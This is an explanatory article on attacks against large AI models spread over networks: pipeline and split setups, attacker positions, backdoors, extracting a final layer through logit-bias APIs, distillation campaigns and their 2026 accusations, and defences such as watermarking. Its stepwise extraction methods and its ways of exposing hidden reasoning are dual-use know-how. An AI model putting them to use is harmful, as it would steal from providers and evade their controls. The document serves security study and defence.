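# Model theft, backdoors and adversarial samples in large AI models distributed over networks

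## How large models are spread over networks and where attackers stand

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, and anyone who then holds the whole list can run the model, change it or pass it on. The language models behind chatbots have from a few billion to well over a hundred billion weights. Companies run them inside phones and browsers or on servers that customers reach over the internet. Companies also train models jointly with other organisations, and sometimes split one model across devices that belong to different people.

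Security researchers worry about three attacks in particular. Model theft means obtaining a model's weights, or a working imitation of the model, without permission. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. An adversarial sample is an input deliberately altered to make an unmodified model err. The difficulty of each attack depends mostly on what the attacker can reach, which depends on who holds which part of the model.

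### A model as a chain of stages

Large language models consist of similar layers in a fixed order (the usual design is the transformer, and its layers go by the name of blocks). A layer takes in a row of numbers for each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and hands a new row of the same length to the next layer. Nothing in the arithmetic requires two neighbouring layers to share a machine. Call a group of consecutive layers on one device a stage. The whole model is then a composition of K stages,

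f = f_K ∘ … ∘ f_1

with f_1 acting first. Write θ_k for the weights of stage k and h_k for its output, so that h_k = f_k(h_(k−1); θ_k), where h_0 is the user's text and h_K is a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate values h_1 to h_(K−1) are activations. They differ from weights in a way that matters throughout: weights stay the same from one request to the next, while activations exist only for the request at hand and depend on what the user typed. The boundary between two stages is a cut, and activations are what crosses it.

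Training adds traffic in the other direction. A loss L measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a gradient records how much L would change if a given number changed slightly. Stage k receives g_k = ∂L/∂h_k from the stage after it. From g_k and its own weights it computes ∂L/∂θ_k, which it uses to adjust those weights, and g_(k−1), which it sends back across the previous cut. No stage needs to see another stage's weights, which makes it practical to train a model in pieces. It also makes a misbehaving stage hard for its neighbours to detect, because they receive only a row of numbers of the expected length.

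A model's weights take up far more space than the activations for a single token. A model with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up 7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14 GB. If the model is cut at a point where the row for each token has 4,096 entries, one token crossing that cut takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, about 8 KB. Roughly 1.7 million tokens would have to cross before the traffic matched the weights in volume, and even then it would be a record of what the model did with those tokens rather than a copy of the weights. Larger models have somewhat wider rows. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives 24 KiB per token for models of GPT-3's width, 12,288. An attacker who wants the weights therefore has to move gigabytes, while one who wants to tamper with a single answer may need to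 change only a few kilobytes.

The figure of 8 KB per token holds only because each stage caches intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. A language model generates one token at a time and runs the entire chain again for each, and every block needs information from all the earlier tokens. With the cache in place, each stage has to send only the new token's activations to the next.

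### Who holds the weights, and what crosses the network

*On Privacy, Security, and Trustworthiness in Distributed Wireless Large AI Models (WLAM)* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides distributed models into two kinds. In the first, the data is distributed, and many devices train on their own data and send updates to a shared model. In the second, the model itself is distributed, and each device holds a different part of it. The division is useful for security because distributing the data normally gives every participant a complete model, while distributing the model can leave each with only a fragment. The most familiar arrangement, however, fits neither kind.

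In a remote service, the provider holds all the weights and the customer holds none. They exchange only text over the public network, sometimes with the model's confidence scores attached. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) object that such services give researchers no access to a model's internal states, but for the provider this restriction is a protection.

The model behind the service is often already split up because it does not fit on one processor. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights, takes up 352 GB at 16 bits per weight. Operators combine two ways of splitting a model. Tensor parallelism divides each layer among several processors, which must exchange results after every layer, so engineers use it mostly inside one server. Pipeline parallelism gives each device one or more whole layers, and Borzunov and colleagues describe it as the usual way of connecting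 separate servers. The reason, according to *Parallax* (2025), is that a pipeline only has to send activations between stages. *Cascadia* (2026) lists NVIDIA's NIM and llm-d, a framework led by Red Hat, among current software for such clusters. llm-d can read a prompt and write the answer on different processors, and systems of that kind also move the cache between processors. For a model of GPT-3's size and a text of 2,048 tokens, the cache takes up 9.6 GB. All of this traffic stays on one operator's internal network, so an outsider still faces a plain remote service, unlike an intruder on that network or a dishonest employee.

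At the opposite extreme, the user's device holds a copy of the whole model. The weights cross the network once, when they are downloaded, and nothing needs to cross it after that. The device's memory limits how large the model can be. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) observes that a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits needs more memory than most flagship phones give to apps, so developers store each weight in fewer bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion weights at 4 bits each, which works out at 2 GB. Apple now has a 3-billion-weight model for its devices, and a 20-billion-weight one that activates only 1 to 4 billion weights at a time. The Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano models to laptops and desktops, and Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how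 much free space Chrome wants*, puts their installed size at about 4 GB.

One product may use both arrangements. Sims, in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model*, points out that Chrome's most visible AI feature, the address bar's AI mode, runs on Google's servers, while the local weights serve only writing assistance and a few smaller features. An attacker who copies the local folder gets the small model and learns little about the weights of the large one. Running a model locally also changes who controls the hardware. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, distinguish users, who ask for answers, from providers, who make the model, and operators, who run the machines. On a phone or a wearable, the user is also the operator, so the provider has to protect its weights on a machine that someone else owns.

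Split inference lies between the remote service and the local copy. The client device runs the early layers, θ_1, and a server runs the rest, from θ_2 on. Neither has to give its part of the model to the other. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a collection of attacks for testing such systems, the client's part starts with the embedding table, which turns each token into an initial row of numbers, and ends at a chosen block. The client then sends the server one row of activations per token. This split is appealing because the raw text stays on the device while the server does most of the computation.

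Split inference becomes a volunteer pipeline when the model is cut in more places and strangers run the other pieces. Petals, the best-known example, lets users run models too large for their own hardware. Each volunteer lends a graphics card that holds several consecutive blocks. The user's program keeps only the embeddings (under 3% of BLOOM's weights), finds a chain of servers that together hold every block, and sends each token's activations down the chain. If every volunteer offers 8 GB of graphics memory, BLOOM needs 44 servers at 16 bits or 22 at 8 bits. In a trial on 14 servers from private owners and university labs in Europe and North America, Borzunov and colleagues measured about 0.8 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for a chat. Later systems with the same basic idea include Parallax and BloomBee. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional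 Communication Optimization* (2026) introduces BloomBee, which compresses the activations to save bandwidth.

Two features of Petals matter for an attacker. First, servers can join at any time, and a new server picks the blocks where the network is short of capacity, so an attacker can take a place in the middle of someone else's model without breaking in. Second, the user sees the output at every point where the model is split, because servers send their outputs to the user's program as well as to the next stage. The program stores these outputs so that it can bring a replacement up to date if a server drops out. Neither feature endangers the weights in Petals, since it serves models that anyone may download, but both could endanger the weights of a private model that a company ran on borrowed machines.

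Federated learning is the standard case of distributing the data. In each round, a central server sends the current weights to many clients, each client trains on data it keeps private, and the server combines the updates they return into a new version. Every client therefore holds the whole model. For the 7-billion-weight model above, a full update would be another 14 GB from each client per round. *Edge Large AI Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this infeasible for large models on small devices.

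The usual remedy is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the clients train while the original weights stay fixed. LoRA, one type of adapter, represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two factors of width 8 together have 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Adapters shrink the updates, but in ordinary federated learning each client still needs the full original model to train them.

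Split learning removes that need by distributing the model during training. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the client keeps the first layers (the head) and the server keeps the rest (the trunk). The client sends the server its activations and the labels (the correct answers), and the server computes the loss and sends back gradients. In a language model, the label at each position is the next token of the client's text, so sending the labels reveals the text to the server. The U-shaped version avoids this by also keeping the last layers (the tail) on the client. The server returns the trunk's activations, the client computes the loss locally, and gradients pass back through the trunk to the head. Each training step then needs four transfers between client and server instead of two, which doubles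 the traffic.

Systems differ in who can change the weights as well as in who holds them. In Petals, users can fine-tune a model, but the servers keep their blocks fixed and only return gradients, so one user's training cannot alter the model that others use. In split learning, the server usually updates its trunk using signals from the clients. Many systems combine split and federated learning, so that several clients train their own copies of the head and a server merges the copies at intervals. Wang and colleagues propose a variant in which devices hold the embedding and task modules, while the server holds the large decoder and trains LoRA matrices attached to it. Such systems distribute both the data and the model, so Yang and colleagues' two categories describe design choices better than they describe whole systems.

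### What an attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Having the weights matters most, because it lets the attacker compute gradients and directly find which small change to an input pushes the output the desired way. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate this from many queries, or build a substitute model and hope that attacks that work on it also work on the original.

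These labels are less clear-cut when a model is split up. The holder of stage k has white-box access to f_k and something close to black-box access to the rest. Many private models are also fine-tuned from public ones, so an attacker may have a good approximation of weights that the owner never shared. *LLM-Attack Suite* by default gives its eavesdropper the publicly released version of the client's layers, which is reasonable because anyone can download it.

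### Six positions and three goals

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates where an attack occurs from what the attacker can do. Most published work on distributed models places the attacker in one of six positions.

The customer can send inputs and read outputs. An eavesdropper sits on the network between two machines. *LLM-Attack Suite* assumes a passive eavesdropper, who only reads the traffic, while an active one can also change it. The standard defence against both is ordinary encryption in transit, with each side proving its identity, and *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) lists it as such. This does not protect against the machines at either end of the connection, which have to decrypt the activations to compute with them.

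The owner of a device, or a thief who steals it, physically holds a machine that runs all or part of the model. Sen and Dasgupta stress that such machines are more exposed than servers in a guarded building, because a person with time and tools can open them, read their memory or replace their software. The data supplier may never come near the model. This attacker writes or edits some of the examples it will learn from, for instance on public web pages.

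The training participant in federated or split learning sends updates, activations or gradients that shape the common model. The server cannot see the participant's data, so it struggles to tell a hostile update from one that merely reflects unusual data. The holder of one stage receives h_(k−1) and should apply θ_k and pass on h_k, but can pass on something else. Both are potential Byzantine participants, meaning members of a shared computation who may send anything, including false results. Borzunov and colleagues note that a Petals server might cheat to influence other people's outputs or to collect a reward for work it has not done.

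One person can occupy several positions at once. For example, any Petals user may also run a server. Several stage holders who pool their weights may have the entire model between them, in which case splitting the model gives no protection.

NIST groups attacks by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy. It puts model extraction under privacy, and both backdoors and adversarial samples under integrity. Grouping attacks by what the attacker wants to do to the model is clearer here, because it separates backdoors from adversarial samples. Copying gives the attacker the weights or an imitation of the model, and leaves the original unchanged. Implanting changes the weights, so the planted behaviour reaches everyone who later uses them. Deceiving causes an error in a particular answer without changing the weights. NIST points out that a backdoor attack requires control over both training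 and some later input, since somebody has to present the trigger. A data supplier who poisons a web page must therefore either become a customer afterwards or choose a trigger that other people will type.

Someone who intercepts activations may also reconstruct the private text that produced them. This threatens user privacy and is a separate problem from model theft, backdoors and adversarial samples.

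The table describes the route that is open in principle for each attacker position and goal. It does not show how often these routes succeed.

| Position | Copy | Implant | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Train an imitation on the model's answers (distillation) | Only where the provider trains on customers' text | Search for inputs that cause errors |
| Eavesdropper | Record weights during a download or a federated round; activations give only indirect evidence | Alter updates, activations or gradients during training | Alter inputs or activations on their way to the next machine |
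| Owner of a device | Read the weights from storage or memory; in a split model, only the local stage | Modify the local copy and pass it on to others | Use the local weights to design inputs that also fool other copies |
| Data supplier | No direct route | Plant examples that tie a trigger to a behaviour | Only with access to later inputs as well |
| Training participant | Keep the shared weights (federated) or the local layers (split) | Send poisoned updates, activations or gradients | Use the weights at hand to design inputs against the finished model |
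| Holder of one stage | Keep θ_k; infer the other stages or pool weights with their holders | Corrupt θ_k, or the signals that train the other stages | Pass on false activations |

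## Copying a model by querying it

A customer can use the answers from a remote service to copy its model in two ways. The customer may be able to calculate some of the weights exactly by choosing inputs whose outputs work as equations. The customer can also collect many answers and train another model to produce similar ones, which recovers none of the original weights but may reproduce much of the original model's ability. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) calls the first aim fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the original on every input, and the second accuracy, meaning a copy that does as well as the original on the tasks the copy's maker cares about.

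Exact calculation has so far yielded one layer of a commercial language model. Imitation has turned into a quarrel between governments.

### Calculating the weights

Carlini and colleagues trace the field of model stealing to work by Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Its question is whether someone can extract a model's weights through its API, the interface to which customers' programs send requests. For a very simple model the answer is yes, and the method is school algebra. Take a model that scores loan applications from n numbers x, such as income and age, and returns the probability

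p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

This rearranges to log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. The customer knows x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in the n + 1 unknown weights. If the model takes ten inputs, eleven well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole model.

This is harder with large networks because nonlinear steps separate their layers. Researchers later recovered small networks exactly by changing the input very slightly and measuring how the output changed. Carlini and colleagues explain that this method fails for language models partly because the inputs are discrete tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, and partly because the models are far larger and contain components that the older methods can't handle. They therefore started with the model's last step, which is a plain matrix multiplication.

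Let h be the last row of activations for some prompt, d numbers long; d is the model's width. A matrix W turns h into one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so each response contains 32,000 logits, but only 4,096 of them can vary independently. If an attacker puts the responses to n prompts in the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden activations. The rank of Q, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed the width d.

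A toy model with five output tokens and a width of 2 illustrates the consequences. The attacker sees only the last three columns of the table.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, C equals 2B − A. For token 4, for example, 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. Any further prompt would also produce some combination of A and B, so the attacker concludes that the width is 2.

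Columns A and B also let the attacker recover W up to an invertible matrix. Together they form a 5 × 2 matrix equal to WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden activations for the two prompts, here (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker does not know G and cannot find it with more queries, because a model with last layer WG and activations G⁻¹h gives the same logits as the original: (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh. For prompt C, the true activations are (5, 0) and the attacker's version has (−1, 2), but both give the logits 5, 0, 5, 10, 5.

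On a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead computes the singular values of Q, which measure how strongly the responses vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models. For five of them, the width they found was within one of the correct value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of the published 768, because the model uses only 757 dimensions in practice.

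Commercial services do not hand out logits. At the time of the study, several returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to any token's logit to make it more or less likely. The combination was enough. If the customer adds a bias B to token i, the service reports y_i = z_i + B − log S, where S is the softmax's unknown denominator. For the token R that was already on top it reports y_R = z_R − log S. Subtracting one from the other removes S:

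z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

An interface that showed five log-probabilities therefore revealed four new logits per query.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models. They extracted all of W from two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost about $200. They estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost $2,000, but did not attempt it, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

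In the smallest LLaMA model, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is under 2% of the model's roughly 7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract the layer before it and no immediate practical harm from the theft of this one, although a model's total size can be roughly inferred from the width. Their result is better read as proof that minor convenience features in an API can leak exact numbers than as a way to steal the whole model, which would require taking the weights from a machine that stores them.

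OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards, using measures like those the paper proposes. Its proposals include removing the bias option, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Refusing such requests makes the attack only about ten times more expensive, because an attacker can still search for the bias at which a token just becomes the most likely one. Each of these measures also restricts developers who use biases to keep a model's output in a required form.

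### Training an imitation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do it to their own models to get cheaper versions. The mathematics is the same when the teacher belongs to someone else. The student's maker sends a prompt x, receives an answer of T tokens y_1 … y_T, and adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = − Σ_t log q_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

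where q_θ is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given the tokens before it. The loss is zero only if the student was certain of every token.

If the service also reveals the teacher's probabilities p, the student can match the whole distribution at each position:

L(θ) = Σ_t Σ_v p(v | …) log [ p(v | …) / q_θ(v | …) ]

with v running over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "rises" 70% of the time, "increases" 20% and "grows" 10%. One sampled answer shows a single word, while the full distribution shows all three proportions at once. But a customer who samples often enough sees the words in those proportions anyway, and the first loss then pushes the student towards the same result. A provider that hides its probabilities therefore makes imitation slower and dearer without preventing it. The customer needs no gradients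 from the teacher either, and never has to learn its architecture.

Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these reasoning traces teach a student model more than the answers do. For example, the answer to 17 × 24 is 408, which contributes only a token or two to the loss, and the student can get it right by memorising it. A trace that splits the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them gives the student many more tokens to match and shows a method that also works for 17 × 26. For hard programming problems, a trace may run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and the checks that exposed them. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI says it guards its models' traces for the same reason, because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

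A student's maker can also use the teacher's judgements. In reinforcement learning, the student produces many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. The teacher can grade these attempts, which shapes the student without giving it any text to copy.

The student does not automatically acquire the teacher's refusals. Someone who collects only helpful answers about code has no examples of the teacher declining to write malicious code, and training on the teacher's answers does not copy filters that run outside it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distilled models in its own experiments gained dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures. An attacker can also use a good imitation to develop adversarial samples against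 the original.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks of the kind just described. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

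Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and its announcement does not include the records an outsider would need to check them.

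The same is true of the larger numbers that followed. On June 10 Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports the letter's figures of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap by five weeks, so adding the figures would count some traffic twice.

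The September account covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five, over periods of very different lengths. The daily averages in the last column are each total divided by the number of days in its period.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
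| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate during those two weeks was about half of Alibaba's. Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it already had, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering on its own systems.

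Most of the campaigns targeted the model's reasoning. Claude's reasoning traces are normally hidden from customers, and Anthropic describes various attempts to make the model repeat them in its visible answer. One laboratory tested over twelve thousand variations, most of which failed, and built a larger campaign on those that worked.

Some of the alleged conduct also affected people who were not involved in distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The forwarded requests included working passwords and surveillance records that customers thought they were giving to a Chinese company's model. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors who had logged other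 people's conversations with Claude, a method that requires no account with the provider.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also made this accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and think the Chinese government likely knew.

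Official backing supports the charge that the campaigns happened, but some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The list may combine several later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates do not fit as written. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable-class model, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

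### How much the copies owe to the originals

NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim about what distillation achieved. They call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Anthropic was more careful in February, saying the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He thought the copiers were producing similar models to sell at a lower price.

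A large language model first learns from trillions of tokens of general text, which billions of harvested tokens cannot replace. The harvested tokens could matter a great deal in the later and much smaller stage of training, where a model learns to reason through problems, write working code and use tools, the abilities that the campaigns reportedly targeted. A large effect is plausible because Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, distillation brought significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested. To measure the effect on Qwen or Kimi, someone would have to train the same model with and without the harvested data, and Anthropic's reports contain no such comparison.

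Anthropic also has a stake in the answer because it supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues that rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence against those limits only to people who don't know about the distillation. The argument may be right, but it gives the company a reason to consider distillation important. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a commentator named Qian, who says such beliefs now shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Z.ai, which was among the accused, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on Anthropic's claims in October.

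Critics also object that the American laboratories built their own models from other people's work. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) compares that case with the distillation accusations, and puts the payment at around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The comparison weakens the claim that learning from another party's output without permission is obviously theft, at least when the claim comes from companies that did something similar, but it does little to show that the distillation campaigns did not happen.

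Copying a model by querying it is also not clearly theft in law. Using stolen credit cards and access keys, as Anthropic says the resellers did, is ordinary fraud. Training on the model's answers is primarily a breach of the provider's terms of service. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that current US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The April memorandum promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said it was "underwhelmed" by these commitments.

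### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Providers mostly try to detect harvesting from traffic patterns. A single request can look innocent, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest harvesting. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further signs. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for single subscriptions with as much usage as a whole enterprise. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because when accounts are banned one at a time, the reseller just opens new ones.

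Request volume alone doesn't reliably show whether an account is harvesting a model's answers. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. No person types that much, but a company that runs its customer emails through Claude could easily exceed it with one repetitive prompt. Even an accurate filter will therefore flag some honest customers. Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its latest safeguards, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. If that rate applies to each request, the filter would wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest requests. Suppose it also catches 90% of harvesting requests. With 1,000 false flags, about 1% of all flags would be mistakes if the same traffic contained 100,000 harvesting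 requests, but more than half would be if it contained only 1,000.

A flagged customer may have to prove their identity or lose the account. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic's measures against persistent abusers include charging them for blocked requests, which would be unfair to anyone flagged in error. Detection also depends on keeping and inspecting records of customers' requests, and some customers pay for a service that keeps none. Pooling those records among companies would reveal campaigns that spread their requests over several providers, but it would reduce privacy further.

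Hiding a model's reasoning withholds the data most valuable for copying it. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, which it encrypts. With Claude Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation that preceded a piece of reasoning, because attackers had used such edits to expose the reasoning. Developers also edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as shortening them. On its help pages, Anthropic offers them a temporary workaround that discards the affected reasoning, but warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens they pay for. Hiding the reasoning also prevents all customers from reading how the model reached an answer, which is often the quickest way to find a mistake in it.

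OpenAI reports that similar work sharply reduced the success of automated attackers in an internal test, where they tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. OpenAI built both the attackers and the defence, so the result is weak evidence of how well an outside laboratory would do with months to try.

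Anthropic's most widely repeated claim concerns the same kind of protection. Headlines in October 2026 reported a fall in distillation of up to 99%. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic itself wrote that "early evidence" suggests a reduction of "around 90 to 99%" in the data that distillers harvest. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range, since a 90% fall leaves a tenth and a 99% fall leaves a hundredth.

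If Alibaba's exchanges between May and July fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. A 99% fall would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic also found that distillation works with fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested, so it is hard to say how much protection a given reduction provides. A company can count only the extraction it notices, and transcripts that pass between resellers and laboratories may never appear in its figures. The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result of the protection.

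A provider can also give suspected distillers less useful answers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to reduce what distillers gain. This hurts a distiller more than a refusal does, because a refusal is easy to discard and a slightly wrong answer goes into the training data. It is also worse for an honest customer, who can complain or go elsewhere after a refusal but may act on a degraded answer without noticing the change. The agencies note that the Chinese companies already test the quality of what they collect to spot such countermeasures, so honest customers are the most likely to miss the alteration.

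*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's filters have often flagged harmless requests and that researchers should expect the same when a model withholds abilities without telling them. The post considers distillation better handled, because the service tells customers when it switches them to a weaker model. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*, however, reports that Fable 5's safeguards against distillation were hidden at first and that Anthropic made them visible after developers protested. The two accounts may describe different dates. Announcing the switch is honest with other customers, but it also shows distillers which requests to change.

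A provider can watermark its answers to help prove copying afterwards, while leaving them usable. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding word determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each position, and the provider slightly raises the logits of one half, the "green" tokens. Ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For 400 tokens, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so a text with 260 green tokens is six standard deviations above the mean, which almost never happens by chance. If a laboratory trains a student model on enough watermarked answers, the student may pick up the same preference, and the provider can use the key to test the student's output for it.

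A student can learn the preference only if the same words tend to be green in the same contexts, but that regularity also helps the laboratory work out the pattern and remove it. Rewriting the answers with another model or mixing them with other data also weakens the signal. The watermark makes the wording slightly less natural for honest customers. In code and arithmetic, the subjects distillers want most, there is often only one correct next token, so the provider must either leave the watermark out or risk introducing an error.

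Fingerprinting compares particular answers instead of word statistics. The owner keeps a list of unusual prompts to which its model gives characteristic replies and tries them on the suspected copy. It can also train its model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, which is technically a backdoor used for defense. A distilled student probably won't give that reply, because the laboratory that trained it would have had to send the secret prompt while collecting answers. Accidental resemblances are more likely to survive distillation, but they are weaker evidence of copying. The public web now contains a great deal of text written by Claude and GPT models, and a model trained on it may echo their phrases, or even introduce itself by their names, although its makers never queried them.

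## Taking the weights from servers and devices

Someone who steals a model's weights has the complete model and can run it without a provider monitoring its use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, describes the financial incentive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while the computing power to run a large language model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Defences against distillation increase the incentive to steal weights, because they make it more expensive to copy a model by a method that looks legal. Anthropic acknowledges this trend in its latest risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document on ai.rud.is.

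### Stolen logins and insiders

RAND lists 38 ways to reach a company's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Most of them are not specific to AI. The weights are files on a server, and a thief who controls an account with access to them can read them. RAND's example of how such a break-in starts is the breach of the password manager LastPass, in which attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

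A stolen credential often gives access to a model but not to its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, they never reached the weights, so they lost all access when Anthropic cancelled the key. If they had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have removed their copy.

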